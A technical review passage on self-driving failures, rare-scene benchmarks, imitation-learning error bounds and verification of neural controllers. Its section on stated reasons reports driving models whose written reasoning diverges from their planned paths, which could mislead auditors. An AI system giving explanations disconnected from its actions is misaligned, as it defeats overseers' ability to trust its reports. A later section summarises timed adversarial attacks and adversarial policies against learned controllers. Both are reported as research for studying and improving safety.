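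Investigators spent more than a year on the Tempe crash. The public record of more recent failures is thinner and consists largely of recall reports, which US manufacturers must file with NHTSA. In three reports filed between December 2025 and July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so they do not establish that a neural network was at fault. The descriptions of the defects still contain some evidence of what the cars had recognised.

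In the clearest failure to respond, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "the software" without naming any part of it. Waymo's first measure was to keep its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding.

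The car may not have known how deep the water was, because cameras and lidar mainly detect the surface, but that uncertainty does not justify its decision. If losing control in deep water is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds about 0.1%. On a fast road, the threshold is higher because stopping risks a rear-end collision. The report does not explain how the software weighed these risks.

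Waymo's cars also recognised stopped school buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again too early. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company had designed its software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and the software began to treat the car as blocking the bus and move it on. The wrong prediction about the bus's intentions triggered a rule that overrode the duty to wait, so better bus detection would not have prevented the error.

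Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

When a car drives into roadworks, it can be hard to tell whether it failed to recognise them or recognised them and responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that might drive at speed through freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The cause was less clear on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to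 avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones more priority, and making the car slow down if it might be in one.

These events were clustered: five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes, whereas human drivers who pass the same confusing cones make partly independent ones. A single unusual road layout can therefore cause several failures before anyone intervenes.

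Waymo began installing the remedy in June, but its cars continued to enter closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. The resulting recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a permanent fix in late November. Its public account mentions only "unusual circumstances" and does not specify the cause.

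One incident before the ban involved a rolling roadblock, in which a highway patrol car drives slowly from side to side across all lanes, with its lights on, to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo car tried to pass and, Rivers reports, briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The Waymo presumably detected the patrol car, since it tried to go around it, but it may not have recognised the patrol car's movements as an instruction to every driver behind. Like the truck carrying traffic lights, this is a semantic anomaly in the sense of Elhafsi and colleagues.

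Waymo's other November recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. A human driver told to wait would assume that the order still applied if a van passed in between. Waymo's account is consistent with two explanations. The software may have dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, which would resemble the failure in Tempe, where the software discarded information it had already gathered about an object. Or it may have kept the instruction and moved anyway, in which case the fault was in its response.

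Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Confusion could mean that smoke blinds the sensors, that the software mistakes it for a solid object, or that the car identifies it correctly but chooses a poor manoeuvre.

| Case | What the car had recognised | Type of failure |
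|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | An object, but not a person crossing | Mainly recognition |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | The stopped bus and its signals | Response, after a wrong prediction |
| Waymo, ramp closures in Phoenix, 2026 | Not the closure signs | Recognition |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Water that might be impassable | Response |
| Waymo, coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, 2026 | Unclear | Recognition, response or both |
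| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic, 2026 | The officer's directions, at first | Memory or response |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |

The flood and school bus cases give some support to Yu and colleagues' view that the main obstacle is shifting from perception to reasoning. However, the sample is small and biased, consisting mostly of one company's cars, which carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. The Tesla visibility crashes, by contrast, were mostly failures to detect a vehicle at all. The recall reports also omit how many closed lanes and stopped buses the cars handled correctly.

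### Scoring plans in rare scenes

Waymo's researchers had already identified several of these situations as difficult. The search criteria for *WOD-E2E*, the company's public dataset of rare scenes, include road closures for construction, uniformed people directing traffic, and flooded roads. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each in 11 categories, and 1,505 of the segments are reserved for testing.

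The estimate that such scenes make up about 0.03% of driving, or one mile in 3,100, comes from 6.39 million miles of logs. An automatic search kept 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of what it found. This share combines all the scenes found, so a single kind, such as a flooded road, must be much rarer. It also leaves out any rare scenes the search missed.

Many benchmarks score a planned path by its distance from the one that the human driver took, which penalises a model for braking where the driver safely swerved. For WOD-E2E, experts instead rated three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path earns the full rating s of an expert-rated path if it stays within set tolerances of it. At normal speeds, these are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Further away, the score falls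 to

s × 0.1^(m − 1),

where m is the larger of the two distances, each divided by its tolerance. The benchmark uses whichever of the three paths gives the model the highest score, averages over the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

A path that deviates from one rated 10 by 1.2 times the tolerance scores 6.3. At 1.5 times the tolerance, the formula gives 3.2, which the benchmark raises to 4. A model that turns right where all three rated paths turn left also scores 4.

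The best of the described entries, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.99, and a much simpler image network scored 7.54. Because the minimum score is 4, a system could average 7.99 with moderately good paths in every scene, or with perfect paths in two thirds of the scenes and completely wrong ones in the rest, and these two results differ greatly in safety.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* introduces *KITScenes LongTail*, a dataset of a thousand scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. On its scoring scale, a path like the expert's scores 10, the right path at the wrong speed 7, a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction 4, leaving the road 1, and a crash 0. Jerky or winding driving lowers the score by up to two points in the top three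 categories. Most of the models tested averaged between 3 and 5.

The largest of the three datasets is the one that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, built from the driving logs of the robotaxi developer Motional. It has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from several US cities. A vision-language model rated the difficulty of candidate clips, and human experts confirmed 82% of those it selected. An odd object was not enough for inclusion, because the situation also had to change what the car did, for example by making it brake or yield. This makes the dataset better suited to testing responses than a collection of unusual objects is. The planning score, from 0 to 100, is

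collision score × road-boundary score × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver).

Multiplying by the two safety scores means that a path ending in a crash earns nothing for being smooth.

All three benchmarks are open-loop, so they don't test whether a car would recover from a small mistake. *KITScenes* reports a correlation of 0.59 between its measure and closed-loop driving in a simulator. Distance from the expert's path had a correlation of −0.45, where a perfect measure of error would have −1.

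### Can general knowledge replace examples?

A fleet may never record a horse loose on a motorway, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about horses. It could recognise the animal, infer that it may bolt, and slow the car down. This is the argument for reasoning models, which write out an analysis of the scene before producing a path. Most are vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further to output driving actions.

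The best evidence from closed-loop driving comes from *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which splits the task between two models. The first generates a detailed instruction from the scene, such as to brake quickly while moving slightly to the right. The second converts the instruction and the camera image into a path. In a simulator, the system beat the best earlier methods by 4.77 points overall and by 8.04 points on 11 scenarios that the researchers classed as long-tail. A larger gain in rare scenarios is what one would expect if general knowledge helps. But a scenario that is rare on real roads may still appear in a simulator's training data, so the result does not show that the system handled something entirely new.

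In a better-controlled comparison, Huang and colleagues trained versions of one driving model on the same clips and changed only whether it also learned from written reasoning about them. The reasoning covered where objects were, why the driver acted as they did, and what would have happened otherwise. The model trained only on paths scored 64.98, and the one that also learned from all three kinds of reasoning scored 73.09. With the reasoning, the model's average distance from the human driver's path was 1.56 metres, down from 1.94.

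Neither model wrote out any reasoning during the test, so the benefit came from training. A version that did reason before planning scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of a comparable model that did not, and took 1.7 seconds per scene instead of 0.2. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly 50 metres in 1.7 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well general knowledge works without driving examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large general-purpose model, located objects correctly less than 3% of the time and correctly answered 38% of multiple-choice questions about the risks of alternative actions. A far smaller model, fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 46% on locating objects and 83% on the questions. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of the questions and the annotators' conventions, so the gap overstates the difference in understanding. Still, general knowledge about a hazard is of limited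 use to a model that cannot estimate how far away the hazard is.

How well the reasoning model Alpamayo 1.5 compares with other driving models depends on what those models were trained on. On *KITScenes LongTail*, where no model had trained on the dataset, it scored 4.69, while three models without written reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52. On nuReasoning, where all the models except Alpamayo 1.5 had trained on the dataset, it scored 50.45, below all the others, including a conventional end-to-end model that scored 55.65. Most of that gap came from driving differently from the human driver, since its collision score was about the same as the conventional model's. Reasoning models therefore seem to have an advantage when no model has trained on relevant examples, but such training can matter more than reasoning.

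### Stated reasons and executed actions

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tested whether the planned paths of ten models matched the actions stated in their reasoning. A small text classifier extracted the steering and acceleration actions from each model's reasoning, and the researchers compared them with the planned path. Depending on the model, at least one stated action differed from the path in 50% to 97% of scenarios. In one example, the reasoning stated that the right side of the lane was closed and that the car would slow down and steer left, but the planned path continued straight at the same speed.

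This is partly because the criterion is strict and requires every stated action to match. The model OneVL carried out 77% of its stated actions, but it carried out all of them in only 39% of scenarios. The text classifier could also have misclassified the reasoning, although it scored 0.95 out of 1 on reworded descriptions of known actions in three languages.

The researchers then converted the stated actions directly into a path, using a simple model of how a car moves, and scored the result. The table shows six of the ten models. Its fourth column covers only scenarios where the stated and executed actions disagreed and one of them scored higher.

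| Model | Score of its own path | Scenarios with every stated action carried out | Disagreements in which the stated actions scored higher | Score when the stated actions set the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 61% | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% | 4.01 |
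| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% | 3.90 |

For eight of the ten models, following the actions they stated improved the driving. These models often described a better response than the one they planned, so the response failure occurred within a single network. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, the best planners of the ten, whose paths were better than their explanations.

In further tests, the researchers removed the reasoning from four models. Scores changed by at most 0.16 points, and three of the four models improved slightly. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models' reasoning so random that it was nonsense, the planned paths remained largely sensible. The written reasoning therefore has little influence on where these models steer. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps as training material but not while driving.

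The researchers conclude that written reasoning is more trustworthy for auditing a model than people commonly assume, because it usually describes sound actions. That seems too generous, because an investigator who wants to know why a car drove into a closed lane cannot find out from a sensible explanation that did not influence the car's path. The explanation could even mislead the investigator by suggesting that the car had recognised the closure when the part of the network that chose the path had not.

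Engineers can design a system so that its written reasoning has more influence on its driving. In SteerVLA, the model that produces the path receives the written instruction instead of the original route command, but it also receives the camera image and could still produce a path that doesn't follow the instruction. Setting the path directly from the stated actions guarantees much closer agreement, but it would have made the two best planners worse. None of these studies withheld a whole kind of situation, such as floods, from every stage of training and then tested a reasoning model on it in closed-loop driving. That would be the most direct test of whether general knowledge can substitute for experience, but it is hard to run on models trained on much of the web.

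## How perception errors become control failures

When a car follows a slightly wrong path, its next camera frame is slightly unlike the training data, so the network is more likely to err again. The controller's own actions cause this distribution shift.

### What ALVINN's driver never demonstrated

The neural network ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University using a road image of 30 by 32 pixels. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images and warned that a network that learns from a human driver needs examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as of accurate driving.

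Later versions of ALVINN learned by watching a person drive, so the recordings lacked off-centre views and the steering that corrects them. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau created these views in software by shifting each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusting the steering to match. One frame therefore gave 15 examples, covering positions up to 1.75 metres off course. ALVINN learned a road in about five minutes and then drove at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed.

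The shifted images covered only one way a drive could differ from the recordings. A typical four-minute training drive included few or no passing cars, and *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* reports that this gap could make the network drive erratically when a car did pass.

### From one mistake to a quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this problem can get. Suppose a controller makes T decisions, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. Let ε be the probability that the controller's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

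As long as the controller stays on the expert's course, it makes Tε mistakes on average, so the probability of at least one is no more than Tε. After a mistake, it may be in a state that the expert never visited, where ε guarantees nothing. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, which adds up to at most T. Therefore

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and 600 steps, or one minute at ten decisions a second, the bound is 360. The total cost cannot exceed 600, so the bound gives no information once ε is above 1/600 (about 0.17%). The bound is also loose at ε = 0.001. If every step carries an independent 0.1% risk of a mistake and the car never recovers from one, it has a 45% chance of making a mistake within the minute, and the expected cost is about 149. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 0.6.

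Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to get close to the lower figure. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), first trains a controller on expert recordings. The controller then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the controller and repeat the process.

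To bound the cost, imagine that the trained controller drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the controller and the expert disagree at that step. Let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert drives afterwards. Moving the handover T times, from the start of the run to the end, gives

extra cost ≤ uTε,

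where ε is now the error rate in the states that the controller itself reaches. In the same example, the bound is 0.6 if u = 1, and 3 if u = 5.

This improvement requires u to stay small, meaning that an expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. This assumption is reasonable for a small steering error on a wide, empty road. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again. The controller must also be able to achieve a low error rate on the enlarged dataset, which includes recovery as well as normal driving.

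Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A controller trained only on expert laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all so similar. With DAgger, the controller never fell off after 15 rounds of training.

This is harder with real cars, because someone has to let a poor controller drive, and people struggle to label steering for a car they are not controlling. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human expert with a second network, a teacher trained in a simulator that gives it the exact positions of all road users. A student network that sees only rendered images then drives every vehicle in the scene, while the teacher supplies the path the student should have planned. After adapting the student to real images, the researchers tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator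 built from real driving recordings. A planner that outputs a single path scored 33.2 out of 100, against 20.7 for the same design trained to copy human driving. A planner that chooses among several candidate paths gained less, scoring 38.5 against 35.7, and its score on the most extreme scenes fell from 32.5 to 21.6.

### Two corrections to the theory

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can avoid the quadratic penalty without any further help from the expert. The network has to minimise the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability that it gives to the expert's action. Instead of counting mistakes step by step, they bounded the probability that the network departs from the expert anywhere in a run. With n recorded runs and N candidate controllers, this probability is of order (log N)/n, however long the run is. A departure costs at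 most T, so

extra cost is of order T × (log N)/n,

which is linear in T.

The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the controller uses the same parameters at every step, and that some candidate controller matches the expert exactly. Human drivers violate the first assumption. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary in the same state, although a condition similar to the one for DAgger prevents it.

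*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where no candidate matches the expert. If the expert never visits some of the states that the controller reaches, the quadratic bound still applies. But if the controller visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most CuTε. With C = 10 and u = 1, this limit is 6 in the example above. Recordings with some untidy driving can therefore be more useful than perfect ones.

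Steering adds another difficulty, because it is continuous. A network can choose correctly between braking and accelerating, but it will almost never output exactly the expert's steering angle, so what matters is the size of each error and whether later steering reduces it. Suppose a car's distance from its intended path changes at each step by

next distance = a × current distance + 1 cm.

If the steering removes a tenth of the car's distance from its path at each step, a is 0.9 and the car settles 10 centimetres off the path. If the network's model of how the car responds is slightly wrong and its corrections increase that distance by 5% at each step, a is 1.05 and the car is 3.5 metres off the path after 60 steps, about the width of a lane.

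*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this kind of exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's recordings but need different corrections. Any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert badly. In a simulation of such a system, random actions eventually did less harm than any of the trained controllers.

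Growth this fast is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found that error did not increase with longer runs for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that sufficiently varied expert data prevents such fast growth, which may help explain why ALVINN's shifted images worked. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time, or draw their actions from a more complex distribution, also did better in their simulations.

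### The brake light

A controller trained to imitate a driver can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions very well in the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The other network's images leave out the dashboard, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives better even though it has less information.

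The shortcut of repeating the previous action can score high accuracy, even though a car that followed it would never begin to brake. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of frames, for three seconds at a time, at ten frames a second. Each braking period lasts 30 frames, so there is one in every 300. The shortcut is wrong in only two of those 300 frames, when braking starts and when it stops, so its accuracy is 99.3%.

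The same problem arises without a dashboard light, because a network that receives several past frames can infer the driver's last action. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in which a network with access to the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without. When the networks drove, the one with past positions covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though both averages varied widely. Another common form is inertia, in which a network that receives the car's speed as input learns that stopped cars stay stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of problems "a standing hazard" and notes that each form has so far needed either its own fix or the expensive remedy of asking the expert again.

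Spencer and colleagues dispute that causality is the real issue. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, the network could observe everything that influenced the expert, so plain copying would find the right rule given a flexible enough network and unlimited data covering every situation. They argue that the brake light predicts well in the recordings but shifts once the controller is driving, because the controller's own actions determine it.

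The disagreement matters most when the driver reacts to something that the sensors miss. If a driver pulls over after hearing a siren and the car has no microphone, the recordings show a car stopping for no visible reason. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, where errors have no time to compound, and shows that methods designed to correct for shifted states cannot help. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes would lead to failures even with unlimited data, so in the siren case adding a microphone would help more than collecting more recordings.

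### When better scores mean worse driving

Compounding errors and causal confusion barely affect open-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners. UniAD's planned paths were the closest to the human driver's, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but it came second to last in closed-loop driving. Hydra-NeXt had an average error of 0.92 metres and drove best. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, but the numbers in its table give −0.14. Either way, path error is a poor predictor of which planner drives better.

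In an even clearer case, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) added a learned forecast of the car's path to a planner that drove well in closed loop. The open-loop score rose, but the car made exactly the same manoeuvres. A car follows only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so a better forecast of the later part improves the score without changing the driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that the planner with the best closed-loop score in a public competition on the same benchmark, nuPlan, was mostly rule-based.

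NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, scores what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds:

collision score × road score × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12.

Wang and colleagues compared eight planners' NAVSIM scores with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in a simulator. The rank correlation was 0.90, far stronger than for path error. The table lists six of the eight planners, with all scores out of 100.

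| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision score | NAVSIM progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

SafeDrive avoids collisions best in NAVSIM, but in Bench2Drive's closed-loop tests it scores below VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both rank lower in NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which they say Bench2Drive penalises. Their own data make this doubtful, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM and still got higher driving scores in Bench2Drive. Those scores also come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately. The planners' training data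 may have differed between the two benchmarks, and eight planners are too few to settle the cause.

NAVSIM still cannot test recovery. Its second version adds views from positions near the human driver's path, but the organisers render these in advance. As *LaWanle* (2026) points out, a planner therefore never sees a view that its own plan produced. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted OpenPilot to closed-loop driving, found that recent planners' near-human NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect their closed-loop ability.

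Some of the disagreement has causes other than compounding errors. Guan and colleagues point out that other road users in a recording do not react to the car. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a plan can be close to the human's path and still be hard for the car's controller to follow.

Open-loop tests have some value, particularly when the scenes are varied. On nuScenes, where most driving is simple, a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road, matched the best open-loop scores. In the more varied scenes of *DriveE2E* (2025), a network of this kind had the largest path error in open loop and also drove worst in closed loop, but the best planner in open loop was not the best in closed loop.

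### Predictions that come too late

A closed-loop score shows that a car crashed but not which internal error led to the crash. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* examined three driving models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values. The probes' target was each model's prediction of where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. The models received vehicle positions directly, so any error came from prediction rather than detection.

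In the two models whose crashes the researchers analysed, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became strong mainly in the last second before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in a second but needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road, including a half-second delay before braking. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, apparently because they had learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue for where to drive.

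The researchers then changed the models' internal predictions, making a model expect another vehicle in its path in some scenes and correcting a wrong prediction in others. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model, and 40 of 64 for a third model that forecasts traffic. This is good evidence that predictions influence plans. But the researchers read the new plans with probes and did not let the cars drive them, so the experiment does not measure how many crashes better predictions would prevent.

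### Attacks on learned controllers

An attacker can exploit the same feedback by choosing when to interfere. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used the fast gradient sign method against networks that play Atari games and sharply reduced their scores. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) did as much damage with a quarter as many altered frames by attacking only at critical moments. A low average rate of altered frames therefore doesn't make a vehicle safe if the attacker can pick the frames just before a junction.

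Some attacks cause control failures without tampering with the sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots in games such as blocking a runner. The opponents often won by moving in strange ways that disrupted the victim's controller, rather than by playing well. The victim did better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it. The victims had learned by self-play, so practice against copies of itself does not necessarily prepare a controller for an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses. On a road, the equivalent would be a driver who confuses an autonomous car by moving strangely, without tampering with its cameras or any road sign.

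### TaxiNet: from an image to a position on the runway

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, shows the whole chain from an image error to a vehicle's movement. It uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate two numbers while the aircraft taxis along a runway: the distance p from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ in degrees. A simple rule converts them into a steering angle in degrees:

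steering = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the network's estimate of p is always 2 metres too high, the aircraft steers until the estimate is zero and settles at p = −2 metres. If the heading estimate is always 5 degrees too high, the aircraft settles parallel to the centreline at the distance where the two terms cancel, which is 5 × 0.44/0.74, or about 3 metres. An error in a single frame matters much less, because later frames correct it. Image errors are dangerous when they persist, such as when a shadow or a marking misleads the network for several seconds.

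In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for such conditions. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network on these cases removed several of the failures.

A search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, attempted a proof for a small version of the taxiing network. Nobody can specify every image a runway camera might record, so they trained a second network to generate an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few numbers representing other variation. Joining the two networks gave a single function with few enough inputs for existing tools to analyse.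 They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image the generator can produce. The proof does not cover snow or unusual shadows if the generator never produces them.

### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Proofs are easier when a controller takes only a few measured quantities as input. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or not at all. Its original logic is a table of over two gigabytes, too large for much certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

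*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver for such networks. Each of the 300 hidden units outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function that standard methods can check. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to try, so the solver splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. The solver proved several properties for every input within a stated region, such as that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain dangerous encounters. It also found an input, one that ordinary testing could easily have missed, for which one network gave a turn advisory that the specification ruled out.

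A proof that each advisory is sensible does not show that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move and how quickly they respond. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) extended the analysis to whole encounters by calculating every position the aircraft could reach if they followed the networks' advisories within assumed limits on their motion. Networks for simplified systems modelled on the ACAS X family passed, but loosening the limits revealed potentially unsafe encounters. The proofs also assume that the measured distances and speeds are correct, apart from any error the analysis explicitly allows for, so they would not protect a drone whose camera fails to detect the other aircraft.

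### The racing drone's limits

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions and had to handle perception errors at high speed without any such proof. One network finds the racing gates in the camera image, and a filter combines these detections with motion data to estimate the drone's position. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, turns that estimate into thrust and rotation commands.

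A drone's estimated position drifts during fast flight, so a controller trained on perfect positions would receive unfamiliar inputs in a real race. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded real flights, measured the errors in the estimates, and added similar errors to the simulator so that the controller could learn to fly with imperfect estimates.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on racing if the drone still works. Its perception system also assumes that the track looks as it did during training. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if, for example, the lighting changes, which human pilots can cope with.

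## What added data, simulation and monitoring repair

Swift, the racing drone, might have coped with different lighting if its developers had recorded or simulated more lighting conditions. They could also have added a monitor to detect unfamiliar images, or raced the drone only in the lighting used for training. Developers of self-driving cars combine all of these remedies. Adversarial training helps little with unfamiliar conditions, because a flooded road, for example, changes the image far more than any perturbation budget allows.

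### Mining recordings for rare cases

A fleet records far more than people can label, so developers need a way to find the few useful minutes. *WOD-E2E* combined hand-written rules with vision-language models to do this. Huang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one front-camera frame per second from 30-second clips and asked it to score each clip from 1 to 10. An unusual event that does not change the car's behaviour scores at most 4, one that prompts a meaningful response such as yielding scores 5 or 6, and an imminent collision risk scores 9 or 10. Taken literally, this rule could discard some of the most useful clips, in which the car should have reacted but did not.

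*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) measures rarity directly. Its method lists the elements in each image, gives rarer elements a higher value and adds up the values. In a simple version of such a score, an element that appears in n of N images is worth log(N/n). Among 200,000 images, a horse that appears in 20 is worth 9.2, and a car that appears in 180,000 is worth 0.1. The method also corrects for the length of the list, so that a busy street does not outrank the horse just because it contains dozens of ordinary objects. But a rare combination of common elements, such as a truck carrying a stop sign, would still score low.

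Mobileye's Meteor starts from failures instead. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), it groups them, proposes a cause, and searches for similar scenes to test whether the model fails on those too. In one example, the proposed cause was that the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Meteor deliberately ignores "black swan" events, combinations of circumstances so unusual that they will probably never recur. Mobileye gives no figure for how much Meteor has improved its cars. Finding similar scenes is also hard, as Embacher and colleagues' tests showed.

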